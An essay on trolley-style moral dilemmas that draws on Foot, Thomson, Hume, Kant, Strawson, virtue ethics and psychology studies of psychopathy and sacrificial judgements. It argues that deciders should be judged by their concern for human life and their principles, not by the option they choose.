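# Judging trolley-style dilemmas by the decider's concern for human life instead of by the choice

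## The trolley problem and the proposal to judge the decider

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when a person may cause one death to prevent several. It comes from comparing imagined cases. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and a bystander can pull a lever that turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a very large man off a bridge into its path. Either act kills one person and saves five. Most people would pull the lever, but according to Chuo University (2025), more people refuse to push the man than push him.

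Psychologists use cases of this kind, which they call sacrificial dilemmas, to study how people make moral decisions. Participants say whether they would harm one person to save the others. Some philosophers and psychologists argue against judging participants by that answer. They think signs that a decider cares about the people on the tracks and is applying a principle are much better evidence of how good or trustworthy the decider is.

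### What Foot and Thomson wanted from the cases

The British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) gave the earliest version of Switch in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. In her version, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men at work on the first and one on the second. She compared the driver with a judge facing rioters who hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. Nobody knows who committed it, and the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one person's death would save five. Foot assumed that we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one, but that most of us would be appalled at the framing, and she wanted to explain the difference.

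Foot took these answers as given and looked for the principle behind them. One candidate was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes bring about, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to intend. The driver only foresees the one man's death, whereas the judge needs it to save the five. Foot tested this explanation on another case. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, who cannot be moved. The hospital may not make the gas, even though no one intends the sixth patient's death. Foot therefore relied on a different distinction, between the duty not to injure people and the less strict duty to aid them. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can, but the judge would have to injure one man to aid five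 others.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1976), in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*, named the puzzle and added the man on the footbridge. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) replaced the driver with a bystander. A driver who does nothing kills the five with his own trolley, while a bystander who does nothing only lets them die. Thomson thought that the bystander may still turn the trolley. If that is right, then "killing one is worse than letting five die" cannot explain why a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to give his organs to five dying patients. She proposed that we may take something that already threatens five people and make it threaten one instead, so long as the means we use do not infringe any stringent right of that one person. Turning a trolley onto a side track infringes nobody's rights, but toppling a man off a bridge infringes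 his, even if he lands unhurt.

Foot and Thomson used these cases to test moral principles, not to judge the driver or the bystander. The philosopher Guy Kahane, in his exchange with the psychologist Paul Conway (Conway and Kahane, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*), points out that they meant the cases as thought experiments, not as dilemmas. Such a thought experiment should be fairly easy to answer, since philosophers use the confident answer to check a principle. In a strict dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines it, the agent ought to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Foot did not think the driver faced a dilemma of this kind. Frances Kamm (2024), who has written on the problem for decades, compares its questions to a detective's questions about who did it and how, though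 a real detective would also ask about motive.

### Utilitarian and deontological reasons

The standard reasons for each answer come from two families of moral theory. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best overall outcome, counting everyone's welfare equally. Five deaths are worse than one, so the bystander should pull the lever, and should also push the man if nothing else in the case affects the outcome.

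Deontologists hold that duties and rights limit what a person may do even for the sake of a better outcome. They can argue that the push violates Immanuel Kant's rule that we must treat humanity "always as an end and never as a means only", because the pusher uses the man's body as a brake. They can also say that rights "trump" utilities, a phrase Thomson takes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Thomson found the Kantian reason too simple as it stood. She imagined a side track that loops back towards the five, so that only the body of the one man stops the trolley from reaching them. The bystander then needs the man there just as the surgeon needs his donor, yet Thomson thought the bystander may turn the trolley. Someone who holds that killing is always wrong will refuse in both Switch and Footbridge, as the University of Colorado course handout *The Trolley Problem* notes.

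Psychologists often call the sacrificial choice (harming one to save many) "utilitarian" and refusal "deontological", after the moral theories, but the labels fit badly. Foot and Thomson both approved of turning the trolley while arguing that good outcomes alone do not settle what we may do. Conway and Kahane disagree about the value of trolley research, but both reject inferring a utilitarian conviction from a "utilitarian" answer. Conway compares the dilemmas to choosing housing. Some people choose a house over an apartment for its size or cost and others because they like the feel of it. They have all chosen a house, but nobody supposes that they are all following a principle of "apartmentness" or its opposite.

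### What a judge could look at

Suppose that Foot's driver steers towards the one man. Someone judging the episode could attend to any of five things:

- the option he chose, which was to steer;
- the result that followed;
- the result he expected, which was one death;
- the reasons he gives afterwards, perhaps that five men would otherwise have died;
- his motive, meaning whatever in fact moved him.

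The result and the driver's motive can each change while his choice and expectation stay the same. Foot remarks that in real life the man on the side track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on as the tram went by. Nobody would die, but the driver's choice, expectation and motive would be the same. Or the driver might have a grudge against the man and be glad of the excuse. His choice, its result, his expectation and what he told the inquiry could all stay the same. An onlooker can see what the driver did and what came of it, and can hear what he says, but has to infer his motive.

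Motive also differs from intention, which is what a person aims at, either as an end or as a means to one. In an example from Foot's essay, merchants sell cooking oil they know is poisonous, and gravediggers who are short of work sell the same oil to create demand for graves. Only the gravediggers intend anyone to die. The merchants could say that the deaths were not part of their plan. Foot comments that even a defender of double effect need not find the least difference between them in "moral turpitude". The merchants had an ordinary motive, money, but they are blameworthy because the prospect of people dying did not stop them. Such a lack of concern can count as heavily against a person as malice does.

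"Moral turpitude" is a term of agent evaluation, a judgement of how good, blameworthy or trustworthy a person is. Act evaluation is a judgement of whether what the person did was right, wrong or permissible. Thomson deliberately keeps to act evaluation. She compares killings with "questions of motive apart", and says that the bystander had excellent motives but may still have wronged the one man, though permissibly. A surgeon who kills one patient to save five would act wrongly despite having good intentions. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, similarly held that motive bears on the worth of the agent but not on the rightness of the act.

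In their 1967 exchange, Foot and Elizabeth Anscombe also evaluate agents, mostly in asides. Foot says that it would be reasonable for shipwrecked sailors to throw someone overboard if they believed they would all drown otherwise, but that one would respect a person who held back from something so appalling. Either choice, then, can leave a person's standing intact. Anscombe, replying in the same issue of the journal, went further. She argued that a rescuer who takes his boat to one person stranded on a rock and leaves a larger group on another wrongs nobody, unless his preference shows "some ignoble contempt". Here the motive changes the verdict on the act itself, so not everyone would accept a clean division between judging acts and judging agents.

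### The argument

The numbered argument below is for judging the decider by concern, which means caring about what happens to the people at stake for their own sake. It is a reconstruction from several authors, and Conway comes closest to stating all of it.

1. People who care about human life choose differently in sacrificial dilemmas.
2. The same choice can come from concern or from indifference.
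3. A test of an agent should tell us what the agent will do in other cases and whether to trust it.
4. So the test should look for concern and for the application of principles, and should not score the option chosen.

The first premise is hard to deny. Philosophers have defended every possible answer to Switch, as Hallvard Lillehammer shows in *The Trolley Problem*, a collection of essays that shares Thomson's title. Helen Frowe argues that the bystander must turn the trolley, and Kamm that the bystander may. Thomson defended turning it in 1985 but later denied that it was permissible. It would be odd to conclude that her concern for human life had changed. Differences in moral theory explain part of the disagreement. Conway reports a survey of 273 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, in which those who identified as consequentialists (the wider family that includes utilitarians)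 endorsed sacrificial harm more often than deontologists and virtue ethicists did.

For the second premise, Kahane observes that a person may endorse the sacrifice after effortful reasoning, or because they lack the aversion most people feel to harming someone directly. People high in psychopathy accept sacrificial harm more often than others do. Refusal is no clearer a sign of motive. Conway describes participants who decline to act whatever the harm or the consequences, and their answers can look the same as those of people who refuse on principle.

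The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is a claim about what a test is for. An examiner who believed that Switch had one correct answer could reasonably grade people on their answer. Conway has a different purpose. He asks the reader to picture the administrator of a hospital overwhelmed by COVID, who must decide which patients to sacrifice so that others live. He then asks whether the reader would want someone who cares about being moral and feels the pull of both options, or someone high in psychopathy who is "largely indifferent either way". Conway offers this as a reason to study the psychology of such decisions, but he does not go further and make it a rule for testing people.

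A person's choice in one dilemma still helps predict their choice in similar ones, since Conway cites research in which people were reasonably consistent in their sacrificial judgements. But the choice is a weaker predictor in different kinds of situations. Kahane notes, and Conway agrees, that a person's willingness to push a stranger off a footbridge does little or nothing to predict their willingness to give up their own income or life for others.

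The conclusion requires both principles and concern because neither alone would be enough to make a decider trustworthy. Applying a principle means deciding for a general reason that one would also follow in relevantly similar cases, including unwelcome ones. A decider with strong feelings but no principle might save the five today and whoever screamed loudest tomorrow. Without concern, a decider might abandon a principle when it became inconvenient, or keep applying it long after it had stopped helping anyone.

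### Four people at the lever

Imagine four people who each face Switch. Ana wants as many people as possible to live, so she pulls the lever. Ben wants all six to live but believes he must not kill anyone, so he refuses. Carl does not care who lives and pulls the lever because he likes the idea of making a trolley swerve. Dora does not care either, and she refuses because she would rather not get involved.

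A scorer who marks the choice groups Ana with Carl and Ben with Dora. Whichever choice the scorer counts as right, one indifferent person passes and one caring person fails. These are Carl and Ben if the right answer is sacrifice, and Dora and Ana if it is refusal. A scorer who could see concern would group Ana with Ben and Carl with Dora.

The second grouping also allows better predictions, for example in two variations of the case. In the first, the side track is empty. In the second, one person is on the main track and five are on the side track.

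| Decider | Switch | Side track empty | One ahead, five on the side track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (cares) | Pulls | Pulls | Leaves the lever alone |
| Ben (cares) | Refuses | Pulls | Leaves the lever alone |
| Carl (indifferent) | Pulls | Pulls | Pulls, and kills five |
| Dora (indifferent) | Refuses | Leaves five to die | Leaves the lever alone |

Ana and Ben disagree only where saving lives requires killing someone. In the other two cases they act alike and save everyone who can be saved without killing. Carl and Dora each go badly wrong once, in cases that hardly anyone would find difficult, and their answers to Switch did not predict it. Their flaws show in a pattern of choices across several cases, so choices can still count as evidence. The argument is against scoring a decider on one choice in one hard case.

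The example stipulates what each person cares about, but a real tester would not know this. If Carl knew that someone was watching, he could learn to leave the lever alone when five people stood on the side track. Anyone who defends the argument therefore has to say whether concern can be detected in a way that an indifferent person could not easily fake. Even if detection were perfect, the man on the side track in Switch might well question whether Ana's concern is the right thing to judge, since he dies whether she or Carl pulls the lever.

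## Why philosophers have judged people by their motives

David Hume, Immanuel Kant and Peter Strawson would each have had an answer for the man on the side track. They all thought the difference between people like Ana and Carl matters, though they disagreed about why, and none of them was designing a test.

### Hume, Kant and Strawson

Hume, in *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, argued that when we praise an action, we are praising the motive that produced it. We cannot see other people's motives directly, so we infer them from what people do. We blame a father who neglects his child because the neglect shows that he lacks the affection a parent should have. Sometimes we blame a man for failing to act, then learn that he had the right motive but was held back by something we did not know about. We then withdraw the blame and think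 as well of him as if he had acted. Since only our view of his motive has changed, Hume concluded that we had been judging his motive.

Hume also saw that actions can mislead as signs of motives. A man who feels no gratitude may still do grateful things and be pleased with himself for having done his duty. Hume says people tend to fix their attention on the signs and partly forget what the signs stand for. Anyone who scores the option chosen in Switch is open to the same criticism.

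But Hume does not think that concern for people can explain every good action. He asks why a man should repay a loan. Affection for the lender cannot be the reason, because the lender may be an enemy, or a miser with no use for the money. Love of humanity in general cannot be the reason either, since Hume does not believe such a passion exists. He thinks we feel for strangers only when something brings their happiness or misery close to us. He concludes that people get the motive for justice from education and convention. The man on the side track is in something like the lender's position, because his claim to his own life does not depend on whether the person at the lever feels anything for him.

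In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as an adult. If the shopkeeper is honest only because a reputation for honesty is good for business, Kant says, he acts in conformity with duty but not from duty. The same motive would lead him to cheat if cheating were more profitable. Because it is partly luck that his interests and his duty coincide, his honesty has no moral worth, meaning that he deserves no credit for acting rightly.

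Kant opens *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* by claiming that only a good will is good without qualification. Intelligence and courage are usually good, but they make a villain more dangerous. A good will keeps its full value even if it achieves nothing, and Kant compares it to a jewel that shines by itself. He adds that a good will is more than a wish, because someone who has one uses every means within their control. Dora, who did not want to get involved, could not claim a good will by saying that she had hoped the five would survive.

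Hume and Kant disagreed about which motives are good. Kant describes a man who helps others because he enjoys making them happy, and denies that this kindness has moral worth. The man's help has moral worth only later, when grief has numbed his sympathy and he helps anyway because it is his duty. Hume thought that an action must be virtuous before anyone can do it from a sense of duty, so some other motive, such as humanity or a parent's affection, has to make it virtuous.

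In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1963) starts with the injured person. If someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident while trying to help me or did it out of contempt. But if he did it out of contempt, I will resent it in a way I would not if it were an accident. Since the pain is the same, the resentment must be a response to something else, which Strawson identifies as the quality of the other person's will towards me, whether that is good will, ill will or indifference. We feel indignation for the same reason when the injured person is someone else.

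Strawson then looks at the excuses that make resentment fade, such as "He didn't know" and "They left him no alternative". Someone who accepts one of these excuses still thinks the injury happened, but now sees that the person who caused it had the regard for others that we demand. One of his examples is a person who reluctantly causes an injury for reasons that acceptably override the reluctance. Ana could honestly offer that excuse to the dead man's family, but Carl could not. This is probably the best answer to the man on the side track, because although he dies either way, only Carl treats his life as worth nothing.

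Strawson thought responsibility depended on more than a person's attitude. According to De Mesel's *P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility*, his later conditions for it include knowledge and the ability to do otherwise. Strawson also noticed that we sometimes stop resenting people and think only about how to manage, treat or avoid them. We tend to do this with anyone who seems to lack a moral sense. When Conway asks about the hospital administrator, he is thinking about management and prediction, but Strawson gives a reason to care about motives even after the event, when there is nothing left to predict.

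### Caring about people or about doing right

Suppose Ana pulls the lever because she wants the five to live, while Eve pulls it because she wants to do whatever is right and has concluded that pulling is right. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that good people are like Ana. He was attacking externalism, the view that judging an act to be right does not by itself motivate anyone to do it. When good people change their minds about what is right, they usually change what they want to do as well. Smith thought externalists could explain this only by assuming that good people have a standing desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. As Bosco (2025) explains in a re-examination of the argument, Smith objected that this misrepresents virtuous people, who care directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of their friends. He called it a "fetish"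 to care about these things only because they are right.

He was building on an example from Bernard Williams, in which a man can save only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. Williams thought that if the man first has to make sure that morality permits a husband to save his wife, he has had "one thought too many". His wife might reasonably have hoped that the thought of her would be enough to move him.

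The simplest reply is that someone can want both things. Ana may want the five to live and also want to act rightly, and the second desire would still move her to help on days when she felt nothing for strangers. *Smith on moral fetishism* (1997) defends the desire to do right against the charge of fetishism and adds that caring directly is not always better. Zhang (2021) takes Smith's side and holds that people count as moral fetishists even if the desire to do right is only part of what moves them. That seems too harsh. A nurse at the end of a double shift may be kind to her last patient partly because she knows she should be, and few patients would think worse of her.

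The same disagreement divides philosophers who write about moral worth. Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, reports that Kant's view that moral worth comes from acting out of duty has lost ground to the view that it comes from responding to whatever makes the act right. Nomy Arpaly is a leading defender of the newer view. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, describes her example of Ron, a Jewish extremist who would like to kill Tamara but holds back because she is Jewish. Sparing Tamara is right because she is a person, but that played no part in Ron's decision, so he earns no credit. On this account, people can earn credit without thinking "this is right", so long as they respond to the features that make the act right.

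Some philosophers reply that this makes it too easy to earn moral worth by accident. In *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2016), Paulina Sliwa argues that a right act has moral worth only if the agent wants to do what is right and knows that the act is right. In *Accidentally Doing the Right Thing* (2020), Zoë Johnson King argues that people do the right thing only by accident if they respond to the features that make an act right without realizing that those features make it right. Both make a version of Kant's complaint about the shopkeeper, though the people they describe have much better motives than the shopkeeper did.

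Ana and Ben can't earn the same credit in Switch under either account, because only right acts have moral worth. If the bystander must pull the lever, Ben's refusal has none, however much he cared about all six people. Sliwa's requirement is stricter, because someone who doubts whether pulling is right may not know that it is, even if it is. To think equally well of Ana and Ben, a judge needs something broader than moral worth, such as Strawson's quality of will, which a person can show even in a mistaken act.

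### Huckleberry Finn and Heinrich Himmler

According to the argument for judging the decider, a person should both care about human life and apply principles. Concern and principles usually support each other, but Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, examined people in whom they conflicted.

Huck, the boy who narrates Mark Twain's novel, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck grew up in Missouri and has never questioned slavery. As Jim gets closer to freedom, Huck's conscience torments him for helping to rob Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, and Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. When two slave hunters ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says "He's white." He thinks he has been weak and wicked. Bennett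 points out that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in, and that he protects Jim only because of a feeling.

Heinrich Himmler commanded the SS and its concentration camps, and was responsible for the murder of millions of Jews. Bennett argues that Himmler had a morality, though a vile one, and found it hard to follow. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler praised his men for seeing hundreds of corpses lying together and remaining "decent fellows". He did not want them to become brutes who no longer valued life. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to a division in his mind, and Bennett agrees. On this reading, Himmler felt some sympathy for his victims but had them killed anyway because his principles required it.

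Suppose an examiner gives one mark for concern and one for applying a principle. Huck gets the mark for concern but not the one for principle, because he breaks the only principle he has. Himmler gets the mark for principle, because he followed his own principle even when it made him ill. If the examiner accepts Himmler's distress as a sign of concern, Himmler gets both marks and scores higher than Huck.

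There are two ways to repair this scheme. The examiner could require that concern influence the decision, which Himmler's sympathy did not do. But principle should sometimes override sympathy. Bennett's example is a mother whose sick child screams and clings to her when the doctor comes. If she acted on her sympathy, she would keep the child away from the doctor. Alternatively, the examiner could refuse to give marks for bad principles. Himmler would then fail, as he should, but the examiner would need a view about which principles are bad. Judging the decider was appealing partly because people who disagreed about the right answer could still agree on who had decided well. That works for Ana and Ben, whose principles are both respectable, but not for every principle that someone might sincerely hold.

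Bennett described how principles and sympathy should be related, though he did not propose a test. Principles guide a person when sympathy fails through depression, anger or meanness. Sympathy gives a person reason to revise a principle after seeing what it leads to, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into something close to a pacifist. Neither should always override the other. Bennett thought it right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War, and right for those who fought not to let its many horrors make them pacifists. His worst case is the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, who preached that the saved would rejoice at the torments of the damned. Bennett calls Edwards's morality worse than Himmler's, and suspects that Edwards had little sympathy to weigh against his principles.

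Philosophers disagree about whether Huck deserves credit. James Montmarquet says he does not, because he never believed he should help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends Huck against this objection. Arpaly thinks Huck has come to see Jim as a person without realising it, and protects him for that reason. If she is right, Huck responded to what made his act right.

Clarke doubts this because of what happens later in the novel. Huck's friend Tom Sawyer turns Jim's rescue from a cabin into a game that lasts three weeks. Huck goes along with it while rats bite Jim and a piece of brass hidden in his food damages his teeth. Huck's sympathy is also limited earlier, on the raft, where Jim says he might have his children stolen out of slavery and Huck feels sorry for their owner. Clarke suggests that Huck may have decided only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than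 other slaves. That would explain the lie to the slave hunters as well as Arpaly's account does, but by her standard Huck would deserve no credit for it.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to score motives. Readers of the novel can see Huck's private thoughts and still disagree about why he lied, and a tester will never have that kind of access. Clarke's evidence about the later chapters suggests a way to make progress, which is to look at how Huck treats Jim at other times and how he treats other people. But it also shows that a person can care deeply about someone on one occasion and hardly at all a few weeks later.

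### Can two good people choose differently?

Virtue ethicists judge actions by asking what a person of good character would do. Rosalind Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) gives the best-known version of this approach, in which an action is right if a virtuous person, acting in character, would do it in the circumstances. Michael Slote goes further and makes an act's rightness depend on the agent's motive.

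Some dilemmas are irresolvable, meaning that there is no overriding moral reason to choose one option over the other. For example, a doctor might have one ventilator and two patients who need it equally. Two virtuous doctors might choose differently in this situation, and Hursthouse's criterion would count both choices as right. A doctor who gives the ventilator to the nearer patient to save himself a walk does not act well, even if he makes the same choice as one of them.

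This seems to be what a defender of Ana and Ben needs, but Hursthouse added an exception for tragic dilemmas, which even a virtuous person cannot come through without damage to her life. Van Zyl's *Can virtuous people emerge from tragic dilemmas having acted well?* discusses this exception using a case from the political theorist Michael Walzer. A politician orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. He believes torture is always wrong, but he is convinced he must order it to save the people inside. Hursthouse would say his decision may be right, if a virtuous person would have made it, but the action may be too terrible to be called right or good. She would not blame him, because the choice was forced on him and he makes it with great pain. Her examples of terrible things include killing people and letting them die, so if Switch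 is a tragic dilemma, the exception could cover either choice. Ana and Ben would then both have decided rightly, and neither would have acted badly, but Hursthouse would not say that either had acted well.

Van Zyl thinks the exception is a mistake. Hursthouse judges an act by what a virtuous person would do in the actual circumstances, and she admits that here a virtuous person would do the terrible thing. If the agent is also blameless, it is hard to see how the act's being terrible could stop it from being right. Van Zyl's main objection is that Hursthouse withholds praise from the politician because of bad luck, since he did not choose to face this situation. Van Zyl would praise him for the courage and wisdom he showed, while accepting that what he did may fill him with sorrow for the rest of his life. She argues that this sorrow is no evidence that he acted wrongly, because it comes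 from his circumstances and not from a flaw in his character.

I find van Zyl's criticism persuasive about the agent but less convincing about the act, because the person under torture has a complaint that the politician's courage doesn't answer. Part of the trouble is the word "right", which some virtue ethicists use to mean "excellent and praiseworthy", while most other philosophers use it to mean "permissible" or "required", as Kawall (2021) notes in *Virtue Ethics, Narrative, and Revisionary Accounts of Rightness*. He suggests that virtue ethicists should say "praiseworthy" when that is what they mean. Hursthouse's claim about the two doctors would then be mostly an evaluation of the doctors themselves, and someone could accept it and still ask whether each doctor's act was permissible.

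Kawall also argues that credit should not depend on a person's whole record. Henri, a petty criminal, learns that his gang has kidnapped a family and plans to kill them. He risks his life, and probably prison, to help them escape. A virtuous person would never have been a trusted member of the gang, so on Hursthouse's account Henri's act does not count as right, even though a virtuous person's refusal to take too large a slice of cake does. Kawall thinks it absurd to rank refusing the cake above the rescue. If he is right, an examiner should be able to recognise concern in someone who has often failed to show it.

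Van Zyl later applied virtue ethics to the trolley cases. In *The Trolley Problem: A virtue-ethical perspective* (2022), she imagines more realistic versions, in which nobody tells the bystander his options. In Switch, he has to notice the lever and has only moments to think. A virtuous person's instincts might prompt him to turn the trolley to save the five, or to hold back to avoid harming the one. In Footbridge, a virtuous person would not think of using the large man as a brake, and would reject the idea as impossible if someone suggested it afterwards. Van Zyl also defends the common verdicts on both cases in *Virtue ethics and the Trolley Problem* (2022), her chapter in Lillehammer's collection.

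Van Zyl's account is weaker support for judging the decider than it first appears. She thinks two virtuous people may act differently in Switch, but partly because they have so little time to decide. She expects a benevolent bystander to conclude eventually that turning the trolley was best. Ben doesn't fit that description, because after years of reflection he still thinks he must not kill the one. In Footbridge, she thinks the choice itself reveals something about character, because someone who is willing to push can see a man as an object.

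### Agent-regret

Hursthouse's virtuous person acts with pain, and van Zyl agrees that she should. Williams explained why a good person might feel this way without having done anything wrong. In his essay *Moral Luck* (1981), he imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Anyone who saw the accident would regret the child's death, but the driver will feel something more because he killed the child. Williams called this agent-regret, which people can feel only about their own actions or actions they took part in. Friends will rightly tell the driver that it was not his fault, but they would have doubts about him if he agreed too quickly and felt no more than a bystander would.

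The driver who feels nothing seems to lack a sense of how serious it is to have ended someone's life, despite making no mistake about the facts or about who was to blame. The same would be true of a bystander who pulled the lever, pointed out that five is more than one, and felt nothing about the death. Ana has even more reason for regret than the lorry driver, because she knew when she pulled the lever that the man would die. Ben should regret the deaths of the five, whom he could have saved.

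Agent-regret is also easier to understand if a moral reason can persist after it is outweighed. Williams thought moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. When we decide between two conflicting beliefs, we reject one as false, but a desire we do not act on can survive as regret for what we missed. Someone who thinks Ana was right to pull the lever can still think that the man on the side track had a claim on her, and that she should not feel as if he had none.

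A person can fail in this way even after agonising over the decision. Van Zyl describes Martha Nussbaum's reading of Agamemnon, the king in Greek tragedy who sacrifices his daughter to save his army. In Aeschylus's play he struggles with the choice, but once he has made it, he carries out the killing enthusiastically and seems not to notice his daughter's suffering. Nussbaum thinks his fault lies in this attitude and not in the decision to kill her.

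A lack of regret is better evidence of indifference than a show of regret is of concern. Himmler suffered and went on killing. People who know they are being watched can feign sadness, which is one reason psychologists have run experiments on visible distress. But a lack of regret can also mislead if the observer arrives too late. Van Zyl points out that a courageous person may need to overcome her grief to look after her family, and that someone who has done nothing wrong should try to resist feeling guilty.

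Van Zyl suggests treating the aftermath as a new set of moral questions, such as whether the decider owes anyone an apology or an explanation, whether she should try to make it up to them, and whether it would be disrespectful to carry on as before. An observer can learn more about whether the dead man's life mattered to Ana from how she treats his family in the following months than from tears, which are easier to fake.

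### If the dilemma has an answer

Hursthouse's argument that two virtuous people can choose differently and both act well applies only to irresolvable dilemmas, and many trolley cases may not be. Foot and Thomson did not intend theirs as irresolvable, and choosing between five lives and one is not a tie like the doctor's choice between two patients. If Frowe is right that the bystander must turn the trolley, Ben made a mistake and five people died because of it.

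I think the argument survives this, but in a weaker form. Its first premise, that caring people choose differently, can be true even if some of them choose wrongly. Doctors who care about their patients sometimes misdiagnose them. We can say that Ben's act of refusing was wrong and still think far better of him than of Carl. Hume and Strawson would both allow this, since Ben's motive and his regard for the six people don't depend on whether he found the right answer.

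Ignoring the choice in every case would be harder to defend, because the easier a dilemma is, the fewer innocent explanations there are for getting it wrong. If someone leaves five people to die when the side track is empty, a sincere moral theory is probably not the reason. If van Zyl is right about Footbridge, pushing the man is also evidence about character, though a sincere utilitarian might push him and be distressed about it. So the case against judging people by their choice is strongest in dilemmas like Switch, where people who clearly care about human life still disagree after thinking hard.

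A mistaken principle also matters more the longer someone acts on it. If Ben's principle is wrong, he will go on letting people die whenever he could save them only by killing someone, and his good motives will not help them. A hospital board choosing an administrator could admire Ben and still want to know which principle he would apply.

Trolley cases hide one useful sign of concern. Hursthouse observed that a virtuous person would be slow to accept that she had to choose between two evils, and would look for another way out. The philosopher who wrote Switch ruled out any other way. Ana and Ben might have shouted to the men on the track or looked for a brake while Carl and Dora did neither, but a form that offers only "pull" and "do not pull" can't record that difference.

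## Why the choice alone does not show concern for life

Psychologists have for years given people questionnaires with trolley-style dilemmas, and some have scored the sacrificial choice as correct and refusal as an error, like those that rules of thumb cause in other kinds of judgement. By that standard most people get Footbridge wrong, since as many as 90% refuse to push. Bartels and Pizarro (2011), in *The mismeasure of morals*, asked what the people who would push are like. Their results became the best-known evidence that the same choice can come from concern for life or from indifference to it.

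### Callous people and the sacrificial choice

Bartels and Pizarro gave 14 sacrificial dilemmas to 208 undergraduates, who answered each one on a scale from a firm no to a firm yes. The students also filled in three personality questionnaires. One measured psychopathy, a combination of low empathy, callousness and thrill-seeking, with statements such as "I like to see fist-fights". Another measured Machiavellianism, a combination of cynicism, emotional detachment and readiness to manipulate people. The third measured how meaningless the students found life, because Bartels and Pizarro reasoned that someone who sees no meaning in life might treat a choice between one death and five as a maths problem.

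Students who scored higher on any of the three traits were more willing to sacrifice someone. The correlations were .38 for psychopathy, .35 for Machiavellianism and .21 for meaninglessness, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Men scored higher on all three traits and were also more willing to sacrifice, and some students may have answered to make a good impression, but adjusting for gender and for this tendency changed the results little. When Bartels and Pizarro analyzed all these factors together, psychopathy and Machiavellianism each still predicted willingness to sacrifice, but meaninglessness did not.

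Bartels and Pizarro concluded that people come to make the sacrificial choice in at least two ways, through deliberation or through a weak aversion to causing a death. Other researchers had already found that deliberative thinkers accept sacrifice more often. Bartels and Pizarro imagine a man who likes the idea of pushing someone off a footbridge whether or not it saves anybody. He would give the same answer as a sincere utilitarian.

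In *Sometimes Psychopaths get it Right* (2014), the philosopher Tyler Paytas thinks the study shows less than readers took from it, because in nine of the 14 dilemmas the sacrifice also saves the decider's own life. In one, a submarine captain can shoot an injured crewman so that the oxygen lasts for everyone else, including the captain. A selfish student could choose to shoot without any concern for the rest of the crew.

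The results for the separate dilemmas support his view. In the nine where the decider's life was at stake, psychopathy correlated with willingness to sacrifice at between .21 and .37. In the other five, which include Switch and Footbridge, the correlations ranged from .06 to .22. The gap was wider for Machiavellianism, with correlations of .20 to .37 in the nine and .04 to .20 in the five. Much of the link between callous traits and sacrifice therefore seems to come from cases where the sacrifice benefits the decider.

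Paytas also objects that a "high" psychopathy score meant only a place in the top third of these students, so possibly none of them were seriously callous. Even the top third leaned only slightly towards sacrifice on average. The students also said what they would do, which is different from saying what would be right. Someone might believe it right to smother a baby to save a cellar full of people, yet know that they could never do it.

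Paytas's last objection is that even if callous people did favour sacrifice, this would be no reason to think sacrifice wrong, because selfish people have no trouble choosing the right option when it is also convenient. Bartels and Pizarro agree that their results cannot settle which moral theory is true. Both positions are consistent with the case for judging the decider, which accepts that Carl may have done the right thing in Switch but denies that he deserves credit for it.

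### Do people who accept sacrifice care more about strangers?

People can score low on psychopathy without being concerned for others, so researchers still had to test whether those who accept sacrifice show more concern elsewhere. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015) tested this in four studies of Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The studies used dilemmas like Footbridge, in which the decider kills someone directly.

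In Study 1, 194 people said whether they ought to carry out each of four sacrifices and how wrong it would be. They also judged six pieces of business misconduct, such as an underpaid executive padding his expenses by about $3,000 a year. Accepting sacrifice correlated with primary psychopathy, the callous and self-serving side of the trait (.29), and with leniency about the misconduct (.25). It correlated negatively with empathic concern, or sympathy for other people (−.14), but that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

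The business result is hard to interpret, as Kahane and colleagues recognised. A convinced utilitarian might also be relaxed about expenses, believing that ordinary rules matter only when breaking them does harm. The link between leniency and accepting the sacrifices was also partly a by-product of psychopathy. Among people with similar psychopathy scores, the more lenient still rated the sacrifices as slightly less wrong, but were no more likely to say they ought to carry them out.

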